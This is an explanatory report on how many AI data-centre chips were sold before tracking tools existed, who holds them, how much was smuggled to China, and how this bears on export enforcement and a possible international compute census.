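# AI chips sold before tracking existed: how many there are, whether they can be tracked, and what they mean for enforcement

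## What are untracked AI chips, and why are there so many?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-centre processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. It is untracked if, after the sale, a regulator, or a body acting for it, cannot check one or more of three things: which chip it is, who holds it, and where it is. Most AI chips in the world's data centres are untracked to some degree. Companies sold them during a boom that began in 2023, under export rules that restricted who could buy them but gave no one a way to look up a chip after the sale.

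The best-known AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia first built GPUs to draw video-game images, but their thousands of small computing cores also suit neural networks, because training consists largely of simple multiplications that can run in parallel. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also have their own AI chips; Google's is called the TPU. The term "AI chip" does not cover gaming cards, although some developers run AI models on them.

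### From the designer to the user

Customers buy AI chips in servers, because a chip needs a circuit board, ordinary processors, cooling, a power supply and fast links to other chips to do useful work. A common H100 server holds eight GPUs, and Nvidia's later Blackwell chips usually come in a rack of 72. Nvidia assembles only some of these machines. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates chip sales, cites a 2023 article that put Nvidia's own H100 servers at about 20% of its data-centre revenue. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro assembled or sold most of the rest.

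At least one company, and often several, comes between a chip's designer and its user. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tells Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the end user, and that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them, which also leaves US law enforcement few chances to detect a diverted shipment, let alone stop it.

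Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) notes that many end customers buy through "multiple" server makers, system integrators and distributors. In its *Segment Information*, a note on where revenue comes from, Nvidia attributes an estimated 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers to end customers in the United States and Europe. Nvidia knows its biggest end customers, since its engineers help them design their systems. But if it had a delivery record for every chip, it would have little need to estimate which continent the chips went to.

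Resale adds to the uncertainty. In its annual report, Nvidia says an unauthorised "gray market" for new and used products makes demand harder to forecast, because the company cannot see who is reselling what.

Google's TPUs have a shorter supply chain. Google buys the chips from Broadcom, which helps design and produce them, and has mostly used them itself or rented them out through its cloud. Google therefore designs, owns and operates those chips. This is changing, since Google has arranged to sell TPUs to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic.

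### Counting chips of unequal power

A plain count of chips is a poor guide to how much AI they could support, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. The usual remedy is to convert every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second (calculations on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a format now common in AI), divides it by the figure for one Nvidia H100, and multiplies by the number of chips:

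H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so a data centre with 10,000 TPUv7s has about 23,000 H100e. All the AI chips sold up to about the end of 2025 came to more than 15 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

H100e is a convenient unit, but it leaves out a lot, including memory and networking. Nvidia's H200 is essentially an H100 with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so the two score about the same in H100e, although the H200 can hold a much larger model. A thousand chips wired tightly together also have the same H100e as a thousand scattered over fifty offices, but only the first group is much use for training a large model. These omissions matter for export controls. When the US government restricted the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia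 had designed for China, in April 2025, it defined the restriction by memory bandwidth and the speed of the links between chips, neither of which H100e measures.

The figure also doesn't translate directly into electricity use, because newer chips do more calculations per watt, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

### What it takes to track a chip

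A tracked chip has a unique identity, a named holder and a known location, all on record, and someone can check them again after the sale. A delivery address is not enough, because it shows only where the chip was meant to go on a particular day.

Identifying a chip is the easy part of tracking it. Chips leave the factory with serial numbers, and recent GPUs can also be authenticated cryptographically, as Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

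The holder of a chip is harder to identify. Each firm in the chain has an invoice naming its own buyer, but no one collects the invoices. Knowing where a chip is may be of little use without knowing who holds it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an attack on tracking proposals, gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server. It could be running regional cloud services for an American company, or it could belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article treats this as a reason to give up on tracking. That conclusion seems too strong to me, because the example shows only that a register needs to record who holds each chip as well as where it is.

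Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces US export controls, had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Researchers have proposed timing a chip's replies to trusted servers, because the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that this reveals little while a chip sits in a crate or warehouse before it is switched on.

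So most chips lack a shared record that ties the chip's proven identity to a holder and a place. Proposals for reform address this gap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests combining location checks with a central chip registry, and CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however many times it changes hands.

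A chip can have some of the three elements but not all of them, so "untracked" is a matter of degree. If a large American cloud company runs an H100 in its Virginia data centre, for example, it has the serial number in its inventory, pays the electricity bill and can send a technician to the rack. No regulator can see that inventory, so strictly speaking the chip is untracked. But the company holds all the information, and it has a legal department and a great deal to lose, so a reporting rule could get the chip tracked fairly quickly.

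A server maker might sell an identical H100 to a distributor in Southeast Asia, which sells it to a local firm, which resells it. These sales may be innocent, or they may follow the route Grunewald describes, in which a shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. The chip still has its serial number, and anyone who manages to connect to it can still verify its identity. But once the shell company is gone, a regulator has no recorded holder to contact.

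### How the stock built up

The rules and the sales grew up together, and the means of checking came last.

- August to October 2022: the US government told Nvidia in August that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. In October BIS published general controls on advanced chips for China. Nvidia brought out modified versions for Chinese buyers, the A800 and H800, which stayed within the limits.
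- October 2023: the government tightened the rules to catch the A800 and H800. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries, among them Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate.
- 2023 to 2026: sales exploded. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $115.3 billion two years later. For the single quarter to July 26, 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported $89.0 billion, nearly six times the whole of that first year.
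- January to May 2025: BIS published a rule that would have required licences for data-centre chips worldwide. In May the government announced that it would rescind it.
- Late 2025: the first location tools appeared, among them Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which the company said a year later it would require of foreign neoclouds (firms whose main business is renting out AI chips), as Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported.

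Revenue rose partly because newer chips cost more. A Blackwell chip costs more than an H100, which cost more than an A100. Even so, Nvidia and its competitors delivered millions of chips before the first of those tools existed.

Export controls did not fill the gap, because licences are decided before a sale takes place. Once the goods have shipped, BIS relies on trade data, intelligence, industry tips, admissions by exporters and occasional visits to overseas buyers. Many sales never required a licence. Customers headquartered in the United States accounted for 69% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, and chips that stay in the country are not exports. The abandoned worldwide rule would have created paperwork for many more foreign sales, but it would have recorded only where the chips were supposed to go.

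Nvidia also had commercial reasons not to add tracking quickly. In its annual report, the company lists mandatory chip tracking as a business risk and notes that Chinese officials publicly questioned the H20's security after American legislators proposed requiring such features.

### Two different worries

One concern about untracked chips is diversion, the movement of a chip to a user or country that export rules forbid. AI Frontiers describes a case that Bloomberg uncovered, in which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. By December 3, 2026, he was telling a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over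 AI and national security*). In a written submission to the same hearing, he added that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

The other concern is whether anyone could produce a complete count of the world's AI computing power. Governments might want one if they agreed to limit the development of advanced AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that if breaking an agreement takes a certain quantity of computing power, inspectors have to verify all the computing power above that quantity. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have governments locate and inventory the AI chips in their larger clusters within 120 days, and would treat even broken chips as working until an international body had certified their destruction. For chips that predate built-in compliance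 features, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a census that would start from the chip makers' sales records, which become unclear after the first buyer or two.

The two concerns involve different chips. The H100 in Virginia hardly matters to someone hunting smugglers, but a census that left out its owner would be badly wrong. The Russian shipment was a serious breach of export controls, but if each of its 8,000 chips was as powerful as an H100, it would make up only about 0.05% of 15 million H100e. Avellar hopes that checks developed for export controls could later serve an international agreement. The technology may well carry over, but a census has to meet a different standard. Feldgoise describes the aim of export enforcement as finding and breaking up large smuggling rings, with no expectation of stopping every chip. A census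 has to account for nearly all chips, including the millions whose owners have done nothing wrong.

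## How much AI computing power has already been sold?

By the middle of 2026, chip companies had probably sold a little over 30 million H100e of AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) implies sales of about 12 million H100e up to mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the next year. Multiplying the two figures gives about 31 million.

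A second method gives about the same answer. Companies had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, including about 4.5 million in the last quarter. If quarterly sales kept growing at their recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, the first half of 2026 added about 13 million, for a total of 33 million. Another quarter of growth at that rate would bring the total to about 40 million by the end of September 2026. The third-quarter figure is an extrapolation, though some evidence supports Google's part of it. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs that quarter, with the computing power of 2 million H100e, twice as much as in the quarter before.

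The end-2025 figure is the firmest of these and the only one that can be broken down. Epoch AI's first release gave a lower figure, 15 million, because it came out in January 2026, before Nvidia had reported on the last quarter. The number of physical chips is also roughly 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The two totals match by coincidence, since some of those chips have less than a tenth of an H100's peak speed and others have two and a half times as much.

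The breakdown by chipmaker below is the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, with a later correction for Amazon. The totals for the last quarter of 2025 come from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

| Maker | Chips sold by end of 2025 (millions) | H100e (millions) | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10.4 | 13.6 | 67% |
| Google | 6.0 | 3.8 | 19% |
| AMD | 0.9 | 1.2 | 6% |
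| Amazon | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.0 to 1.1 | 5% |
| Huawei | 1.25 | 0.7 | 3% |

Nvidia sold about half of the chips and two-thirds of the computing power. Google accounted for well over a quarter of the chips, most of which it kept, but less than a fifth of the power, because many of its TPUs are small, cheap chips built for running AI rather than training it.

### From revenue to chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI mostly estimates the numbers from financial data. Nvidia's quarter from late July to October 26, 2025 illustrates the method. Nvidia was then selling the last of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and two versions of Blackwell, the B200 and the newer B300.

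1. Start with data-centre revenue, which was $51.2 billion.
2. Subtract networking, meaning the switches, cables and other parts that connect chips. Computer Weekly reported $8.2 billion for that business, which leaves $43.0 billion.
3. Subtract software and cloud rental. Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95% to 99% of the remainder. At 97%, that is $41.7 billion.
4. Divide the money among chip models, mainly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors. Epoch AI's estimates for October imply about 65% for the B300, 30% for the B200 and 5% for Hopper, or $27.1 billion, $12.5 billion and $2.1 billion.
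5. Divide by price. At $43,000, $37,000 and $25,000 a chip, Nvidia sold about 630,000 B300s, 338,000 B200s and 83,000 Hoppers, roughly 1.05 million chips in all.
6. Convert to H100e. Each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 and each Hopper as one, so the quarter comes to about 2.5 million H100e.

The inputs after the second step are all uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each one a range, such as $38,000 to $49,000 for the price of a B300. It then runs the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The median result is the estimate, and the central 90% of results is the error range. For B300s sold between July and September 2025, the estimate is 541,000, with a range of 461,000 to 638,000.

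That is one of the better-known figures. According to Epoch AI, the true number for most entries in the database could be about 1.5 times higher or lower than the estimate. The total should be more reliable than a typical entry because some errors cancel out. But a mistake about the price of Nvidia's main product would shift the estimates for many quarters in the same direction.

### What happens when an input is wrong

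If chips were cheaper than assumed, the same revenue means more of them were sold. If the B300 sold for $38,000, the estimate for the example quarter rises from 2.5 to 2.7 million H100e. At $49,000, it falls to 2.3 million.

A wrong product mix is harder to spot because it can push the chip count and the H100e count in opposite directions. If a tenth of the quarter's hardware revenue came from Hoppers instead of B300s, as assumed, the number of chips would rise by 7% because Hoppers are cheaper, but the number of H100e would fall by 3% because they are also less powerful.

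The effect is much larger for Google, whose chip generations differ more in computing power per dollar. A million dollars buys about 370 of the older TPU v5e, totaling 74 H100e, or about 244 of the newer v6e, totaling 226 H100e. In January 2026 the researchers concluded that Google had switched to new models faster than they had assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, this raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%.

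Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's sales can be checked against the company's own figures. Jensen Huang said in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China. (The slide listed 6 million Blackwells because Nvidia had begun counting the two pieces of silicon in each one separately.) Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. If Huang's counts are right and the missing Blackwells were ordinary ones, the estimated world total is about 0.9 million H100e too low. The gap could also mean that Nvidia sold more of its cheaper, weaker Blackwell variants than the model assumes, in which case the shortfall in computing power is smaller.

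The match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip, which implies 4 million chips. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion to Hopper, which would mean 5 million chips at the same price, and rounding doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also found a bug that had made their prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so they raised their price assumptions again, which partly fitted the estimate to that figure. They had reasons for the increase, since some of Nvidia's revenue comes from whole servers.

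### The other makers

Google does not report what it spends on TPUs, so Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's AI chip revenue, which was about $20 billion in 2025. Roughly 65% of that came from custom AI processors, and Google probably accounted for about 90% of that portion, or about $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of the chip's silicon, memory and packaging. This gives about $12,000 for a TPU v7, in line with two outside reports, although one research firm put it at $8,000.

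The estimate for Amazon depends mainly on one sentence from the company, which announced in February 2026 that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI had previously inferred about 2.5 million, largely from the size of Amazon's data centres, and it cut the figure in March. The difference was about 0.7 million H100e, as much as Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025 combined. The number of older Amazon chips is still a guess, between 200,000 and a million, but they are so weak that the uncertainty hardly affects the total.

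Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei, so it relies on analysts' estimates, which conflict. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips for 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. Epoch AI sides with SemiAnalysis because its work is more detailed, and suspects that the government counted only chips made entirely in China. The disputed 600,000 chips make a large difference to estimates of China's supply but amount to only about 2% of the world total of 20 million H100e.

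### Sold but not yet running

Chips usually go into service some time after they are sold. In its reference case, Epoch AI assumes a delay of one quarter, so the computing power running at the end of 2025 equals what companies had sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If the delay is two quarters, the figure is 12 million.

The right delay is uncertain. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, said in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, and by late 2025 it was giving the time in weeks. But Nvidia can record a sale when it delivers chips to a server maker, well before a cloud company receives the finished machine. Some data centres also have to wait for electricity. Sales are growing so fast that even a short delay has a large effect. The last quarter of 2025 accounted for about a fifth of all the computing power ever sold.

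The 16 million figure is a better guide to how much AI the world could run at that moment, but the 20 million figure is more relevant to a register of chips, because chips still in crates also have owners. Neither figure subtracts chips that have broken down or left service, though Epoch AI expects this to make little difference while the stock is growing so quickly.

### What the count leaves out

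The database covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from late 2022, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei from 2024. It omits many earlier chips, but they add little computing power. Nvidia's A100 went on sale in mid-2020 and has about a third of the computing power of an H100. Even if Nvidia sold 200,000 A100s every quarter until the end of 2021, close to its pace in mid-2022, they would add less than 400,000 H100 equivalents, under 2% of the total at the end of 2025.

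Epoch AI's total also leaves out some data-centre chips. It counts sales of Nvidia's L40, a lower-grade chip from 2023, as zero, although one analyst forecast $2 to $3 billion in sales for that year. It also excludes Amazon's Trainium3, released in December 2025. Including gaming cards would not change the total much, since Nvidia has recently earned close to 90% of its revenue from data centres.

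Among the smaller makers, Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, most of them probably old models with a small fraction of an H100's power. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper, but probably fell short. Microsoft, Cerebras and Groq also have their own chips. Epoch AI thinks that all the makers it leaves out account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, a judgement based partly on informal knowledge of the industry. Ten per cent would be around 2 million H100e, more than AMD had sold. The omitted amount could also grow, because Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's first chip in 2026, as CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported.

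### How fast the total grows

Epoch AI has published two growth rates that seem to conflict. One is 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or a doubling every seven months. The other, from October 2026, is 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months.

The researchers fitted both growth rates to quarterly sales, although Epoch AI presents the 3.3-fold rate as growth in "total available computing capacity". The rates differ because they cover different periods. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 met the demand that ChatGPT had set off, quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages 3.3-fold a year. The 2.5-fold rate therefore describes recent growth better, because the 3.3-fold rate includes a surge that has ended.

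Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between products, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next generation of chips, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

The stock grew slightly faster than sales in 2025. It tripled, while companies sold 2.7 times as much new computing power as in 2024. The stock grew faster because it was so small to begin with. Companies sold about twice as much computing power in 2025 as in all the earlier years of the count combined. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too, and by mid-2026 its growth had already slowed to 2.6-fold a year.

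### How old is the stock?

Chips sold before 2025 made up slightly more than half of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025, but only a third of the computing power. Chips sold before 2024 accounted for about 15% of the total number and about 8% of the computing power.

Older chips lose weight in the total even if every one of them keeps running:

| Chip | Sold by end of 2025 (millions) | H100e per chip | Total H100e (millions) |
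|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Nvidia H100, H200 and H800 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Google TPU v4 to v5p | 3.3 | 0.07 to 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Google TPU v6e and v7 | 2.7 | 0.9 to 2.3 | 3.0 |

Nvidia has sold about 1.5 million H20s, the weakened chip for China, and about as many B300s. A register would need about the same number of entries for each model, but the B300s have 17 times the total computing power of the H20s when measured by peak speed. That measure undervalues the H20's fast memory.

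By mid-2026, chips sold before 2024 had fallen to about 5% of the total computing power sold, and chips sold before 2025 to about a fifth. Their share would probably be even smaller if measured by capacity to run AI agents, which is closer to how companies now use AI. That capacity depends on memory and links between chips as well as raw speed, and Epoch AI estimates that it grew 4.6-fold worldwide in the year in which computing power grew 2.6-fold.

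## Who holds the chips, and how many are in unknown hands?

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That is about 14 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by then. CoreWeave, the AI developer xAI, the carmaker Tesla and Chinese companies buying through official channels held about 2.6 million more.

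That leaves a little over 3 million H100e, about a sixth of the total, for which nobody has published a list of owners. This remainder includes smuggled chips, which make up about a fifth of it if Epoch AI's median estimate is right.

### The largest owners

The five companies are often called hyperscalers. Nvidia tells investors that its large cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't give each company's share. Epoch AI divides up the total using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what Microsoft and Meta spend on buildings and equipment. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google 9% each, and Oracle 7% to 8%. The hyperscalers also have Google's TPUs, Amazon's own chips and most of AMD's.

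The combined figure is more certain than the split between companies, because Nvidia's statements limit what it could be. Errors in the split would matter little to a register, because each company can count its own chips.

Power capacity is the best evidence of how many chips CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has. As it prepared to go public, CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. It had added 197,000 of those GPUs and 290 of those megawatts during the year, or 1,472 watts for each chip and its supporting equipment. In 2025 it reported only megawatts, of which it added 490. The newer Blackwells use more power, so at roughly 2,000 watts per chip, that means about 245,000 more GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave has about 850,000 H100e, including chips waiting for a data centre to be ready.

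Epoch AI estimates that xAI holds about 550,000 H100e, based on the capacity of its two large data centres near Memphis. Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025.

It is not always clear who counts as a chip's owner. Outside investors own part of one of the Memphis sites, for instance, so a register would need a rule about who reports the chips there. The owner is often not the user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users*, 2026), so a complete list of owners would show very little of what either company uses.

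An owner's nationality doesn't show where its chips are, since American hyperscalers also build data centers abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a separate estimate, based mainly on customs records, that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

### Owners without a public list

Dozens of neoclouds other than CoreWeave, including Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, probably own most of the remaining 3 million H100e. Other owners are companies that want to run AI on their own machines, and scientific institutions such as the US national laboratories.

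Chips held by governments are harder to count separately. Nvidia attributed about 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", its term for projects that foreign governments support to build up their countries' AI capacity. But Epoch AI notes that companies, many of them neoclouds, appear to own most of these projects, so adding the sovereign projects' chips to the neoclouds' total would count many chips twice.

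The best-known neoclouds may account for only a small part of the remainder. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it was larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that holds for computing power, those 15 companies had less than 850,000 H100e between them. More than 2 million would then belong to smaller or Asian cloud companies, other businesses and institutions, and smugglers' customers.

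No regulator has a record of most AI chips sold before tracking existed, but their owners do. A government with the legal power to ask could find most of the owners by starting with Nvidia and moving on to the server makers, then their customers.

Tracing a smuggled chip tends to lead to a shell company, but outsiders can sometimes identify the holder anyway. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, bundled into much larger contracts. That is a tiny number, but the purchases show that buyers inside China may leave a paper trail, because selling these chips is not illegal there.

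### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling. It estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100e into mainland China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3% of all the AI computing power sold by then. The estimate excludes diversion to other countries, such as the shipments to Russia through India.

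Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. Two cases make up about 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed servers on to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to Bloomberg, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites.

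Neither case establishes how many chips reached China. The Supermicro indictment specifies about $510 million of servers that did, though prosecutors also allege that most of the front company's orders went there. The missing Megaspeed chips might not have gone to China.

Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation to get from these cases to a total. The logic is easier to follow with a single value for each input, here the midpoint of the researchers' range or their median:

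1. Add up the documented cases, which come to about 282,000 H100e.
2. Discount the two large ones. The researchers assume that between half and all of the Supermicro chips reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing 50,000. The midpoints bring the total down to about 191,000.
3. Allow for false or exaggerated reports. Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of what remains is accurate, which leaves 153,000.
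4. Divide by the share of smuggling that comes to light. If that is 25%, the true total is about 610,000.

The full simulation gives a somewhat lower median for this method, 530,000.

The estimate depends most on its last step, the detection rate. Epoch AI's range for this rate is 10% to 80%, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. If the other inputs stay the same, a rate of 80% lowers the total to 191,000 H100e, and a rate of 10% raises it to 1.5 million. The published range for this method is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone can produce nearly all of the spread.

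Nobody has measured that rate for AI chips. The researchers based their median partly on detection rates they put at 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. They also argue that detection should be easier than for some other illegal trades, because catching a regular smuggler exposes earlier shipments. This argument seems reasonable, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 15% and 50%.

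Two cases dominate the documented total, which makes the choice even harder. If large schemes nearly always get caught, the undetected share comes from small dealers and may be modest. But a single undiscovered scheme the size of the alleged Supermicro operation would add 50% to the documented total.

### A second count, from the buyers' side

Epoch AI made a parallel estimate from the market inside China, multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to have restricted chips. Epoch AI estimates there were 38 to 150 sellers that year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling without a reseller.

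The estimate's weak point is sales per seller, for which Epoch AI's usual range is 204 to 12,000 chips a year, a roughly 60-fold spread. The resulting estimate has a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The headline estimate combines the two methods, with more weight on the diversion cases. Its range is narrower than either method's, partly because the researchers averaged random draws from the two simulations, so a high draw from one often offset a low draw from the other. This is reasonable if the two methods' errors are independent, but less convincing if both methods miss the same chips, such as those bought by a large buyer that has avoided both prosecutors and journalists. The lower end of the range, 290,000, calls for particular caution because each method on its own allows for a lower number.

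### Do other estimates agree?

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It models two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small batches from resellers and send them on. In the other, cloud companies with real operations act as fronts, buying in bulk and diverting part of each order.

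They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The quantities that sellers mentioned implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but the authors call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can easily advertise chips they don't have, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 is 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS figure. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI took its ranges for the number of sellers and their sales from the CNAS model. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts smuggling at 452,000 H100e through 2025, and it also builds on the CNAS estimate for 2024.

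The estimates for 2025 differ more, mainly because they assume different mixes of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median is 280,000 chips against ChinaTalk's 216,000, a gap of 30%. In H100e the gap is more than 50%, because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the smuggled chips were Blackwells. The Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

Customs records offer a check that doesn't depend on a guessed detection rate. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. We would expect such a gap if smugglers hid shipments from Malaysian officials and then declared them in China, where they had less to fear.

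At the same ratio of dollars to computing power as in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. However, some of the servers may not have contained AI chips, and two countries' trade figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as how each treats goods in transit. The 180,000 may also include chips already counted in the documented cases, since Megaspeed's data centres were in Malaysia. Still, the comparison makes very low estimates of smuggling harder to believe, especially as it covers only one route and only what Chinese customs recorded.

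Tracing individual shipments is much harder. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, less than half a per cent of the Malaysian gap.

### Chips that China bought or made legally

Chinese companies also have many foreign chips that they bought lawfully. ChinaTalk estimates these purchases at about 460,000 H100e through 2025:

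| Chip | Number bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, before the October 2022 controls | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 22,000 |

Later rules restricted all of these chips, but the earlier sales were not smuggling. The totals are fairly reliable because Nvidia designed most of the models specifically for China and the companies report their revenue. The A100 figure is the least reliable because Nvidia sold that chip everywhere.

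China's own chipmakers had supplied about 900,000 H100e, most of it from Huawei. The world total of 20 million leaves out about 200,000 of that, which came from smaller makers such as Alibaba and Cambricon. American export enforcement has no authority over any of the Chinese-made chips, but an international census would need to count them and would depend on the Chinese government for the figures.

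### The Hong Kong stockpile

In late 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), a House committee found that the Commerce Department had approved sales of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Crawford notes that there is no public count of how many arrived.

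Many of the chips may be in Hong Kong. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there in early November 2026 (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). The Chinese government had not approved large imports because it wanted companies to rely less on American technology. It had let some chips in, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

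The stockpile has about 600,000 H100e, nearly as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. People in the trade know which city these chips are in, so they are not missing in the same sense as smuggled chips. But Reuters did not identify the owners, and high prices in mainland China create a strong temptation to move the chips quietly. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan there, about three times its price a year earlier. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had already travelled through intermediaries and indirect routes.

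### Chips rented to Chinese companies

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without owning them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, cites a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese internet company Tencent access to 15,000 B200s from a Japanese cloud company. Such rentals were generally legal at the time. On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department introduced licensing requirements for some overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

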